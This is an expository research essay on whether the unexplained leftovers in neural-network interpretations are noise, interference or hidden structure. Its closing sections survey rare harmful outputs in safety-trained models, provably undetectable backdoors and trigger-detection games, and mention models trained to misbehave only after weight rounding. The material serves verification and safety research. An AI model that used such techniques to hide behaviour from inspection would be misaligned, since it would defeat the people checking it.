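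Having less computation can also make more structure worth describing. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with enough computation can apply the rules, but one with less has to learn about the shapes that form and move across the grid. Similarly, an analyst without enough computation to repeat a network's training needs a description such as "it attends to larger numbers", plus a list of exceptions.

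To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stops improving, the estimate is a million bits of structure, with 3 bits per token left as noise. They use this method to compare sets of training data. The method should also work for SAE errors, since a researcher can collect millions of them from one model, but it is less suited to leftover weights because each network provides only one set.

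### Replacing the leftover with random numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the leftover in the attention scores of their largest-number network more directly. The entries in the four leftover matrices are nearly normally distributed, but they could still be arranged in a pattern. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, for example, destroys the picture without changing the number of pixels at each brightness.

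To test whether the entries were arranged randomly, the team randomized all four matrices, multiplied them together, and recorded the largest difference within a row. Over 100 repetitions, this was 1.31 ± 0.13 when they shuffled the actual entries and 1.31 ± 0.14 when they drew new ones from a normal distribution. The trained network's value is just under 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. An analyst who assumed the leftover was random would therefore underestimate its largest effect by about 30 per cent. That estimate would still be much closer than the upper limits the team proved without multiplying out all four matrices, the lowest of which was about 5.7.

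Gross and colleagues note that the errors are larger for larger numbers, and suggest that the training data are the cause. When the largest number in a list is 60, the next largest is about 15 lower on average, compared with only about 2 lower when the largest is 8. Noise is less likely to change the answer when the gap is wide, so training does less to reduce it for large numbers. If this is right, the leftover has a pattern, but the pattern only reflects where noise was less likely to change the answer.

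Researchers could check this explanation in two ways. First, they could shuffle the entries only within each number's row of the embedding matrices, which would keep the larger errors for larger numbers but destroy any other arrangement. If the row difference then stayed near 1.85, the size of the rows would account for it. Second, they could train a network on lists in which the gap does not grow with the largest number and see whether the excess disappears.

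The result comes from a single network. Across all 151 networks the largest row difference was 1.99 ± 0.68, but each would need its own comparison with random replacements. The test also measures only the largest row difference, so it would miss any pattern that leaves that value unchanged.

A leftover can fail this test without affecting the network's answers. Causal scrubbing tests for such an effect by replacing an activation with its value on a different input that is equivalent according to the explanation. In the list 3, 9, 20, 5, for example, the explanation implies that the last number has almost no influence on which numbers receive attention. The analyst can therefore use the attention scores that the network would compute if 17 were attending instead of 5, and check whether the answer is still 20. These replacement values are more realistic than random numbers because they come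 from the network itself. If accuracy falls, the leftover contained information missing from the explanation. If accuracy holds, the leftover made little difference on the inputs tested, though it could still matter on rare ones.

In an online discussion in 2024, a member of the team described very preliminary results from networks that do modular addition. When they replaced the supposed noise with random numbers, the results got worse for more compact explanations, much as the proven bounds did. The leftover seemed both structureless and impossible to bound for only a narrow range of explanations. If this holds more widely, many proofs fail because the explanations are incomplete, and harmless noise is a smaller obstacle than it appears from the largest-number task.

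### What singular values can and cannot reveal

Random matrix theory makes it possible to test a weight matrix without running the network. If an $m\times n$ matrix, with $m$ no larger than $n$, has independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, almost all its singular values lie in the range

$$\sigma(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)\quad\text{to}\quad\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range and distribution of the singular values of a large matrix whose entries are independent random numbers. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, the range is 0.64 to 1.92. If some singular values fall well outside it, the entries are not independent random numbers.

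Staats and colleagues found many such outliers in the query matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the law. But a matrix can fit the law and still contain structure, because singular values measure only how strong each direction is, not where it points. Rotating the directions of a random matrix to line up with features would leave all its singular values unchanged.

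They therefore also compared the directions in each weight matrix with the main directions of the activations that enter it. In one BERT matrix, directions with unusually large or small singular values had overlaps above 0.5 with a main activation direction. Directions with singular values in the expected range had much lower overlaps. For a random direction in that 768-dimensional space, the best overlap would typically be about 0.12. In Pythia, the strongest directions began to line up with the activations within 1,000 training steps, while the weakest did so only late in training.

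Small singular values can matter because they can be a result of learning. In a square matrix, the expected range extends down to zero, so no value can fall below it. In the 1,024 by 4,096 example, however, the range starts at 0.64, and training can push a value below that, which weakens one direction relative to the rest. Staats and colleagues warn that deleting such values could undo a model's safety training, but this is a guess, since their fine-tuning experiment used ordinary yes-or-no questions about short texts.

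A direction that is weak in one matrix can also be important to another part of the network. In 2024, Nicola Cancedda found an example in Llama 2 models. The weakest directions of the unembedding matrix have little effect on the logits, but signals along them produce *attention sinks*, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Cancedda could suppress large parts of the spectrum and keep the loss low, as long as the attention sinks remained.

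Even truly random weights can be essential. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent when they trained every layer. In both classifiers, they then deleted singular values from those two layers until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The fully trained classifier still reached 50 per cent, but the one with frozen layers did no better than random guessing.

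The frozen weights would pass any fair test of randomness, but the later layers had learned to work with those particular values. An analyst who assumed that the frozen weights and the later layers were unrelated would estimate an accuracy close to chance. The analyst therefore needs to ask whether the leftover is random *given the rest of the network*. Kolmogorov's measure for this is $K(x\mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the leftover $x$ given the rest of the network $y$ as input.

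### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Activations raise a different problem, because a network with random weights can still produce activations that look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. As a control, it used the trained models but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

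Researchers automatically scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate the latent. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as those on trained networks. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too. The control scored close to chance.

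The text is a likely source of this structure. Except in the control, where the embeddings change, a random network gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, so an SAE can easily find a latent for "the". Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may preserve or increase the sparse structure in their input. Either way, an SAE can find clear features that the network never learned.

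To distinguish the networks, they used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate each latent. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. The control also had high entropy, because its activations were mostly noise. High entropy is therefore a sign of learning only when the latents can also be described well.

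Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on SAE errors and found structure, even in the nonlinear part of the errors. Some of that structure could come from the text. Repeating the experiment on a model with random weights would show how much.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the leftover contains only structure, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and no added noise. Some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best found 43 per cent. The unexplained 29 per cent came entirely from real features and the SAEs' mistakes. Most of the features were also missing from the part the SAEs supposedly explained.

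They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.79 for explained variance, compared with 0.85. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

One of the versions was less random than it may seem, because its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction that has turned that far can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has separated the network's features from its noise.

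### Random, interfering or meaningful

Interference has structure but serves no purpose. Olah and colleagues showed this with a toy model that uses a matrix $W$ to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and its transpose to expand them again, so the virtual weights between features are $U=W^TW$. All 10,000 of these weights can be computed from the 2,000 numbers in $W$, so the interference among them has a short description and is not random in Kolmogorov's sense, even though the model would work better without it.

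To tell interference from useful weights, Olah and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference became more regular but still did not match between the models. This comparison is easy in a toy model, where the features are known. In a language model, the analyst would first have to match features between the two networks, and a useful mechanism might exist in only one.

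Measuring each weight's effect on the loss requires only one network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. Suppose a weight adds $a$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$. Removing the weight changes the loss at that position by

$$\Delta\ell=\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-a})\big)+a\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$$

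where the last term applies only if $j$ is the correct token $t$. If $a$ is 1 and $p_j$ is 0.1, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065 when $j$ is wrong and raises it by 0.935 when $j$ is right. The weight is therefore helpful if $j$ is right more than about 6.5 per cent of the time. For the weight from "IN" to "utions", $j$ is never right, so the weight can only do harm.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate the averages. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48 per cent were helpful on average and 13 per cent had no effect. The combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones, and 2.4 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the benefit. The researchers measured each weight separately, however, and they expect that removing many together would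 have effects these measurements miss.

The table shows the expected result of each test for the three kinds of leftover. "Random" here means random given the rest of the network, so the frozen layers in the image classifier count as meaningful.

| Test | Random | Interference | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights with random numbers and compare a chosen quantity | No clear difference | Often a difference | Often a difference |
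| Compare two training runs | Unrelated | Mostly unrelated | Similar, if both learned the same mechanism |
| Remove the part and measure the loss | Little change | Little change or an improvement | Loss rises |
| Use values from equivalent inputs (causal scrubbing) | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |

An analyst needs two tests to tell whether a leftover is randomness, interference or useful structure. Replacing weights with random numbers can separate randomness from the other two, and removing the leftover can then show whether it is interference or useful structure. Removal alone cannot separate randomness from interference. The leftover in the largest-number network's attention scores has already failed the randomness test. If Gross's explanation is right, removing that leftover should not reduce accuracy.

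Whether a weight is helpful also depends on the inputs. A weight that is useless on the training data can still change the output on unusual text, and one hypothesis is that interference helps cause *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but say they are "not fully convinced".

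## Whether small errors cancel or add up across layers

The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues became loose because they allowed for all the unexplained errors adding up in the same harmful direction. ARC assumes in its estimates that errors mostly cancel. These two assumptions give very different answers even for a single layer, and the gap can widen with each later layer.

### Typical and worst-case totals

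Suppose a neuron adds $n$ numbers, each of which is wrong by either $+e$ or $-e$. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error is $ne$. If the signs are random, its usual size follows from the average of its square:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_i e_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[e_ie_j]=ne^2$$

Suppose $n$ unrelated errors, each of size $e$, are added together. Any two are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the products of pairs in the squared total average to zero, and the typical total is $e\sqrt n$. For 10,000 errors, this is $100e$, compared with a worst case of $10{,}000e$. A total beyond $600e$ would occur less than once in 30 million tries.

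Suppose a network has ten layers of 10,000 neurons, with no nonlinear functions, and every weight is randomly either 0.01 or −0.01. If each input is wrong by $e$ in a random direction, each neuron in the first layer is typically wrong by $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,e\times0.01 = e$. The error stays about this size through all ten layers. An analyst who assumes the worst case at each layer multiplies the error by 100 each time and gets an upper bound of $100^{10}e = 10^{20}e$.

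No set of input errors could produce an output error that large here. The ten matrices multiply into a single matrix whose entries are also around 0.01 in size, so the largest possible error in any one output is only about $80e$. Almost all of the $10^{20}$ comes from analysing the layers separately, which assumes that the errors are the worst possible for every neuron in every layer. That cannot happen, because errors that are the worst possible for one neuron are not the worst for most of its neighbours.

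For the errors to cancel, they must also have no common direction. If each of the 10,000 errors is shifted in the same direction by 1 per cent of its size, the shifts add up to $100e$, as much as the random part. With a million errors, they add up to $10{,}000e$, ten times the random part.

Computer arithmetic is a well-studied test case, because computers round the result of almost every calculation. The traditional limit on the rounding error in a sum of $n$ products grows in proportion to $n$, while a probabilistic limit, which treats the errors as random, grows with $\sqrt n$. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports that $\sqrt n$ matches observed errors far better in low-precision calculations on graphics chips. In *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019), the probabilistic limit was up to 100 times tighter than the traditional one, but it failed for long lists of non-negative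 numbers.

Rounding errors add up when they all have the same sign. Suppose a computer that stores only whole numbers starts at 1,000 and adds 0.4 ten thousand times. It rounds each result back down to 1,000, so the total never changes, although it should reach 5,000. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) warns that rounding errors may not average to zero in practice.

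### Why certified limits loosen with depth

*Interval bound propagation* is a common way to prove limits on a network's output. Given a range of inputs, it calculates the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take. To add two numbers, it adds their lowest values and their highest values separately. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative end of the range with zero. This takes little computation, but the ranges do not record how the numbers vary together.

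Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer takes the sum and difference of those, giving $2a$ and $2b$. These also lie between −2 and 2, but a program that tracks only the range of each value reports −4 to 4, because it doesn't account for $b$ cancelling in one output and $a$ in the other. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the reported range is −1,024 to 1,024.

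*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes a measure of this loss called *tightness*, the width of the true range divided by the width of the reported one. For a network without nonlinear functions, it compares

$$|W_L\cdots W_2W_1|\quad\text{with}\quad|W_L|\cdots|W_2|\,|W_1|$$

where the bars replace every entry of a matrix with its absolute value. On the left, positive and negative effects can cancel before the signs disappear. On the right, they cannot. In the example, tightness falls to 1/32.

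*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports the same pattern in tests on image classifiers. Before training, tightness fell exponentially with depth and more slowly with width. ReLUs cause a further loss because the program also stops tracking how each output depends on its input. As a result, the limits for deep networks often become vacuous, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how an analyst can get tighter limits by solving an optimisation problem for each neuron, which can take the dependencies into account.

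### Training networks to have tight limits

If all the weights in the example were positive, nothing would cancel and the reported ranges would be exact. A developer can therefore make a network easier to verify by training it to rely less on cancellation. *Certified training* does this by including in the training loss the worst output that the ranges allow. In wide enough networks, it brings the reported ranges closer to the exact ones.

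*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combined this with learning from a teacher. The teacher network was first trained to resist attacks that search for adversarial examples among slightly changed images. A student network with the same seven-layer design then learned to match the teacher's answers on altered images, while a second part of its loss penalised wide ranges. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when unchanged, the percentage it classified correctly under attack, and the percentage for which a verification program proved that no permitted change could cause an error. Permitted changes are measured in brightness steps out of 255.

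| Images | Change per pixel | Network | Unchanged | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | About 0 |
| | | Student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | About 0 |
| | | Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | Teacher | 46.8 | 33.2 | About 0 |
| | | Student | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

The figures for the teachers' proofs come from a small check, in which the program failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, but the contrast with the students is still large. With changes of two steps, the teacher withstood attacks on 72 per cent of the images, but nobody could prove that a better attack would fail. For the student, the share of images that withstood attacks was only about three percentage points higher than the share proved safe. However, the student lost nine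 points of ordinary accuracy, and almost 20 points when the changes could be up to eight steps.

Loose limits are therefore partly a result of how developers train networks, and changing the training can remove most of the looseness. Supporters of fine-tuning a network towards its explanation hope to do the same. But these guarantees cover only small changes to particular images, in networks far smaller than language models.

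### How much interference a layer can tolerate

Superposition makes some interference unavoidable. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the interference as about $\sqrt{k/d}$ when $k$ features with random directions are active in a space of $d$ dimensions. With 100 active features and 10,000 dimensions, a feature that should read 0 typically reads about 0.1 or −0.1. A network that computes with such readings must stop the errors from growing.

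Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this with features that are either 0 or 1. A single ReLU can compute whether two features are both present:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

Suppose each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. If neither feature is present, the sum inside the ReLU is at most −0.8, so the output is 0 and the error disappears. If one is present, the sum can reach 0.2, and the ReLU passes this error on. A ReLU therefore removes errors only when its input stays negative despite them.

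Two ReLUs together can also correct errors in a feature that is present. *Rotations in Superposition*, which tests a later version of the theory, uses the function

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1.5)$$

This returns 0 for any reading below 0.25 and 1 for any reading above 0.75, so it removes errors smaller than 0.25. With only $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$, the error would double at each layer. A reading of 0.9 would become 0.8, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the feature would be lost.

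Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer that works on many overlapping features at once. They alternated it with layers that compute to imitate very deep logic circuits, where errors could otherwise grow exponentially. The correction works only if the interference is already small, on the order of $1/\sqrt d$, and the number of features is at most about $d^{1.5}$. The result also requires that few features are active at a time, and it covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs. As Shi and colleagues point out, the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch, and a theoretical design does not show that training would find it.

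*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a different design, which recovers every feature exactly after each step, so errors do not accumulate at any depth. The basic form of this design allows at most two active features.

### Many small networks inside a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended the theory from logic gates to whole networks. It describes how to store many small networks, or circuits, in one large network, and finds that how many fit depends on their total number of weights. A reader then calculated that the noise would grow too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) acknowledges the problem and corrects the design.

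Let $T$ be the number of small circuits, $d$ the width of each, $D$ the width of the large network, and $z$ the number of circuits active on a given input. The new design copies each neuron of a circuit into several neurons of the large network, and no two circuits share more than one neuron for any of these. An active circuit still leaks some signal into inactive ones. In the next layer, the weights of all those inactive circuits send the leaked signal back as noise. Without correction, the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. If ReLUs keep the inactive circuits switched off, little noise can return, and the error at layer $l$ is only about

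$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}\;\frac dD$$

In one example, a network of width 10,000 holds 10,000 circuits of width 10, and only one circuit is active. Giving each circuit its own neurons would require ten times as many neurons. If an active signal has size 1, the leaked signal is about 0.03 in the first layer. Without correction, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 per layer and reach about 1,000 by the tenth layer. With correction, the formula gives an error of about 0.3 at the tenth layer.

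The design assumes that few circuits are active, that inactive circuits ignore small disturbances, and that different circuits have unrelated weights. It also estimates the largest error by treating the errors as draws from a normal distribution, so even this "worst case" depends on an assumption of randomness that a strict proof could not make.

The table compares the main capacity results, leaving out logarithmic factors:

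| Result | What fits in a network of width $D$ | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Storage without computation | Exponentially many features | Those with few active features |
| Hänni and colleagues | Deep circuits with about $D^{1.5}$ gates per layer | Nearly all inputs with few active features |
| *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* | About $D^2$ ANDs of chosen pairs | All inputs with at most two active features |
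| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | About $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ small circuits | Those with $z$ active circuits, if errors behave randomly |

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected design on a network with hand-set weights. The network was 1,000 neurons wide and contained 557 circuits of width four, each of which rotated a two-dimensional vector at every layer when switched on. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a constant guess for the first four of five rotations, but all 557 did so only for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

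The predictions were good while the errors were small. But once the signal that keeps a circuit switched off was wrong by more than 0.25, the error passed through the step function. Neurons that should have been off switched on and let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". Cancellation within each layer kept the noise small at first, but could not contain it once errors passed through the step function.

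One of the researchers later wrote that the predictions hold when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004, where $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ is the width of each circuit and $D$ is the width of the network. In a network 1,000 neurons wide, that allows 250 circuits of width four, few enough for each to have its own neurons. If the same threshold holds at width 10,000, it allows 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit separately. Real language models may have far fewer circuits than these limits allow. Bushnaq reports from very early work that models such as GPT-2 Small rarely seem to have more separate pieces of circuitry than a layer has neurons.

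### Disturbing real models

Rounding a model's weights disturbs every layer at once. To save memory, developers often round the weights of large language models to about four bits each, which allows only 16 different values. The rounded models usually score close to the originals on standard tests.

A rough calculation shows how much rounding errors must cancel for a model to work. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each randomly 1 or −1, and weights with a standard deviation of 1. If each weight is rounded to one of 16 values, spaced 0.4 apart from −3 to 3, it changes by at most 0.2 and typically by about 0.12. The neuron's output is typically about 64 in size, and rounding typically changes it by 7.4, or 12 per cent. If every weight changed by 0.2 and all the changes pushed the output in the same direction, the total error would be 819, nearly 13 times the usual output. A model with dozens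 of layers could not work with errors close to that size.

Cancellation helps less when weights are stored with fewer bits. In the same example, the typical change rises to about 25 per cent of the output with three bits and 58 per cent with two. A single very large weight can have a similar effect. If one weight is 15 and the 16 values have to cover the range from −15 to 15, they are two apart. Every weight between −2 and 2 then rounds to −1 or 1, so the ordinary weights keep little more than their signs. Developers can limit this by giving each small group of weights its own range.

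Heimersheim and Mendel disturbed activations in GPT-2 Small directly and found *plateaus* around them, where small changes to the activation hardly affect the model's output. A correction mechanism should produce plateaus because it removes errors below some threshold. Hänni and colleagues cite these experiments as weak evidence for such a mechanism.

The theory also predicts that the direction of a step matters. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a random step of length 1 typically moves the activation by only about 0.04 along any particular feature. The step function above would erase that change, but not a step of the same length along the feature. Lee and Heimersheim did find that random steps affected predictions less than equally long steps along SAE errors or along the difference between two real activations.

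However, that result has a simpler explanation that involves no correction. Later layers may just respond more strongly to the directions in which activations usually vary. The plateaus are more specific evidence of correction, because a purely linear response would have no flat region. Both experiments used a small model from 2019, and neither shows how a current model responds to errors in every layer at once.

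### When someone chooses the input

In the example with 10,000 dimensions, 100 random active features cause interference of about 0.1. If the network stores a million features, someone who knows their directions could pick the 100 that overlap most with the feature being read. Each would contribute about 0.04, for a total of 4, four times the reading of a feature that is present.

Li and colleagues proved that a network computing the AND of every pair of $m$ features needs a width on the order of $k\log m$ to be right on random sets of $k$ active features, and on the order of $k^2\log m$ to be right on every such set. With 100 active features, the second width is roughly 100 times the first. The theory does not model which features can occur together in real text, so it leaves open whether real text ever activates a set on which the narrower network fails.

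Random tests can also be misleading about the average number of errors. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, none of the 4,096 random trials had errors, yet the exact average was about $2.8\times10^{19}$ errors per trial. Extremely rare trials produce so many errors that they dominate the average. The simulation had vastly more features than any real network could, but it shows why a sample without failures may reveal little about how much damage a failure would do.

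Training gives a reason to expect errors to cancel on inputs like the training data, where errors that add up and spoil predictions raise the loss, but not on other inputs. Rounding the weights, for example, introduces fixed errors, and the input determines whether they cancel. In the neuron with 4,096 inputs, activations whose signs matched the errors would change the output by about 410, more than six times the output's usual size. Earlier layers may never produce such activations, but a good average score after rounding doesn't show that they never do. Researchers would have to search for inputs that produce them or prove that none exist. Some developers have trained models to misbehave only after rounding.

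## Whether behaviour that matters can hide in the leftover

Researchers usually score an explanation by its average performance, and a rare behaviour has almost no effect on an average. Suppose an explanation recovers 99.9 per cent of a classifier's accuracy. If the network misbehaves on one input in a million and the explanation misses this, the score falls by only 0.0001 percentage points, so the missing 0.1 per cent could include 1,000 behaviours this rare.

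Loss can penalise a single mistake much more heavily than accuracy does, but a rare mistake can still have almost no effect on the average. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3 nats per token, which rises to 10 when an analyst replaces its activations with their averages. An explanation that recovers 99.9 per cent of the difference has a loss of 3.007. Now suppose that on one token in a million the model correctly predicts a continuation to which the explanation gives a probability of two in a billion. That mistake adds about 20 nats to the explanation's loss on that token but only 0.00002 to its average loss, which is 1/350 of the 0.007 gap. It would have to add 7,000 nats on that token to account for the whole gap. If the rare situation never comes up in the test text, the mistake does not affect the measured loss.

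Rare behaviours still occur once enough people use a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model receives a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will appear once a day on average. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million random trials without a harmful answer, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the trials.

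Angell and colleagues also gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | The model's most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
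| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63 per cent of requests. But if the judge's error rate was the same for all five models, Olmo's result means that the rate was at most about one in 50,000. Errors at that rate could explain only a quarter of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. So safety-trained models can keep rare harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The experiment does not show which parts of the networks produce it.

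### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A *backdoor* is a secret way to make a network give a different answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key and use it to work out how to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The classifier would work normally for everyone else.

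They proved two main results about what such a company could do. The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice that a backdoor is there.

The second result removes that possibility for certain simple networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, no efficient program can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. One version of the proof covers networks that use cosines in place of ReLUs, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other covers ReLU networks and assumes that it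 is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data.

The second result means that a leftover can pass every efficient test of randomness and still contain a behaviour that someone put there. It also limits what efficient programs can prove about robustness. Suppose such a program could often prove that small changes to an input never alter a clean network's answer. It could never prove this about a backdoored network, because the claim would be false. Running the program would therefore help tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying that networks are robust.

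The networks in the second result are much simpler than a language model, and only their output layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive if training also changed the hidden weights, but they proved that anyone can rewrite a network into one of about the same size, with one extra layer, that further gradient descent does not change. Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to remove something a designer wants to keep, although a rewritten network might look unusual to someone who inspects its weights.

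A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Under some conditions on the task, this stops any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise, with some loss of accuracy. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor around larger changes.

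Attackers may also have simpler options, such as training a model to misbehave only after rounding.

### Whether the 2026 lattice results affect the theorem

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems used in cryptography. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. If all lattice problems became easy, the proof for the cosine networks would no longer guarantee anything.

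The new algorithm works only on structured lattices. These have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and the attack exploits those properties (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on systems built from either kind of lattice. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that problems on unstructured lattices are hard.

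The backdoor proof assumes that no efficient method can find short vectors in *every* lattice. A fast method for one special family does not contradict this, so the theorem appears to stand. This also holds for the slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers that followed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, because the Cryptography Incident Review Group describes these as attacks on structured lattices too. A claim from August 2026 could have mattered more because, according to fprox in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, it would have affected encryption based on a close relative of the problem in the backdoor proof, but the post's title has since been updated to include the answer "No!".

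The other results do not depend on lattices. The one for arbitrary classifiers assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also needs.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance if they can recognise the input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal F$ and a probability distribution over inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the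 altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

If the defender has unlimited computation, the best achievable chance of being right is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The *VC dimension*, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function to match every possible pattern of answers. The defender looks at the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and becomes suspicious if the actual answer is different. To make this reliable, the defender repeats the prediction with new random inputs and takes a majority vote.

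If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor is active on one input in a billion, the defender is wrong in about one game in a million. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is usually at least as large as its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights and a backdoor active on one input in a million, the product of the two is 1,000, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing at random.

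Realistic defenders also have limited computation. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that reading it does not help.

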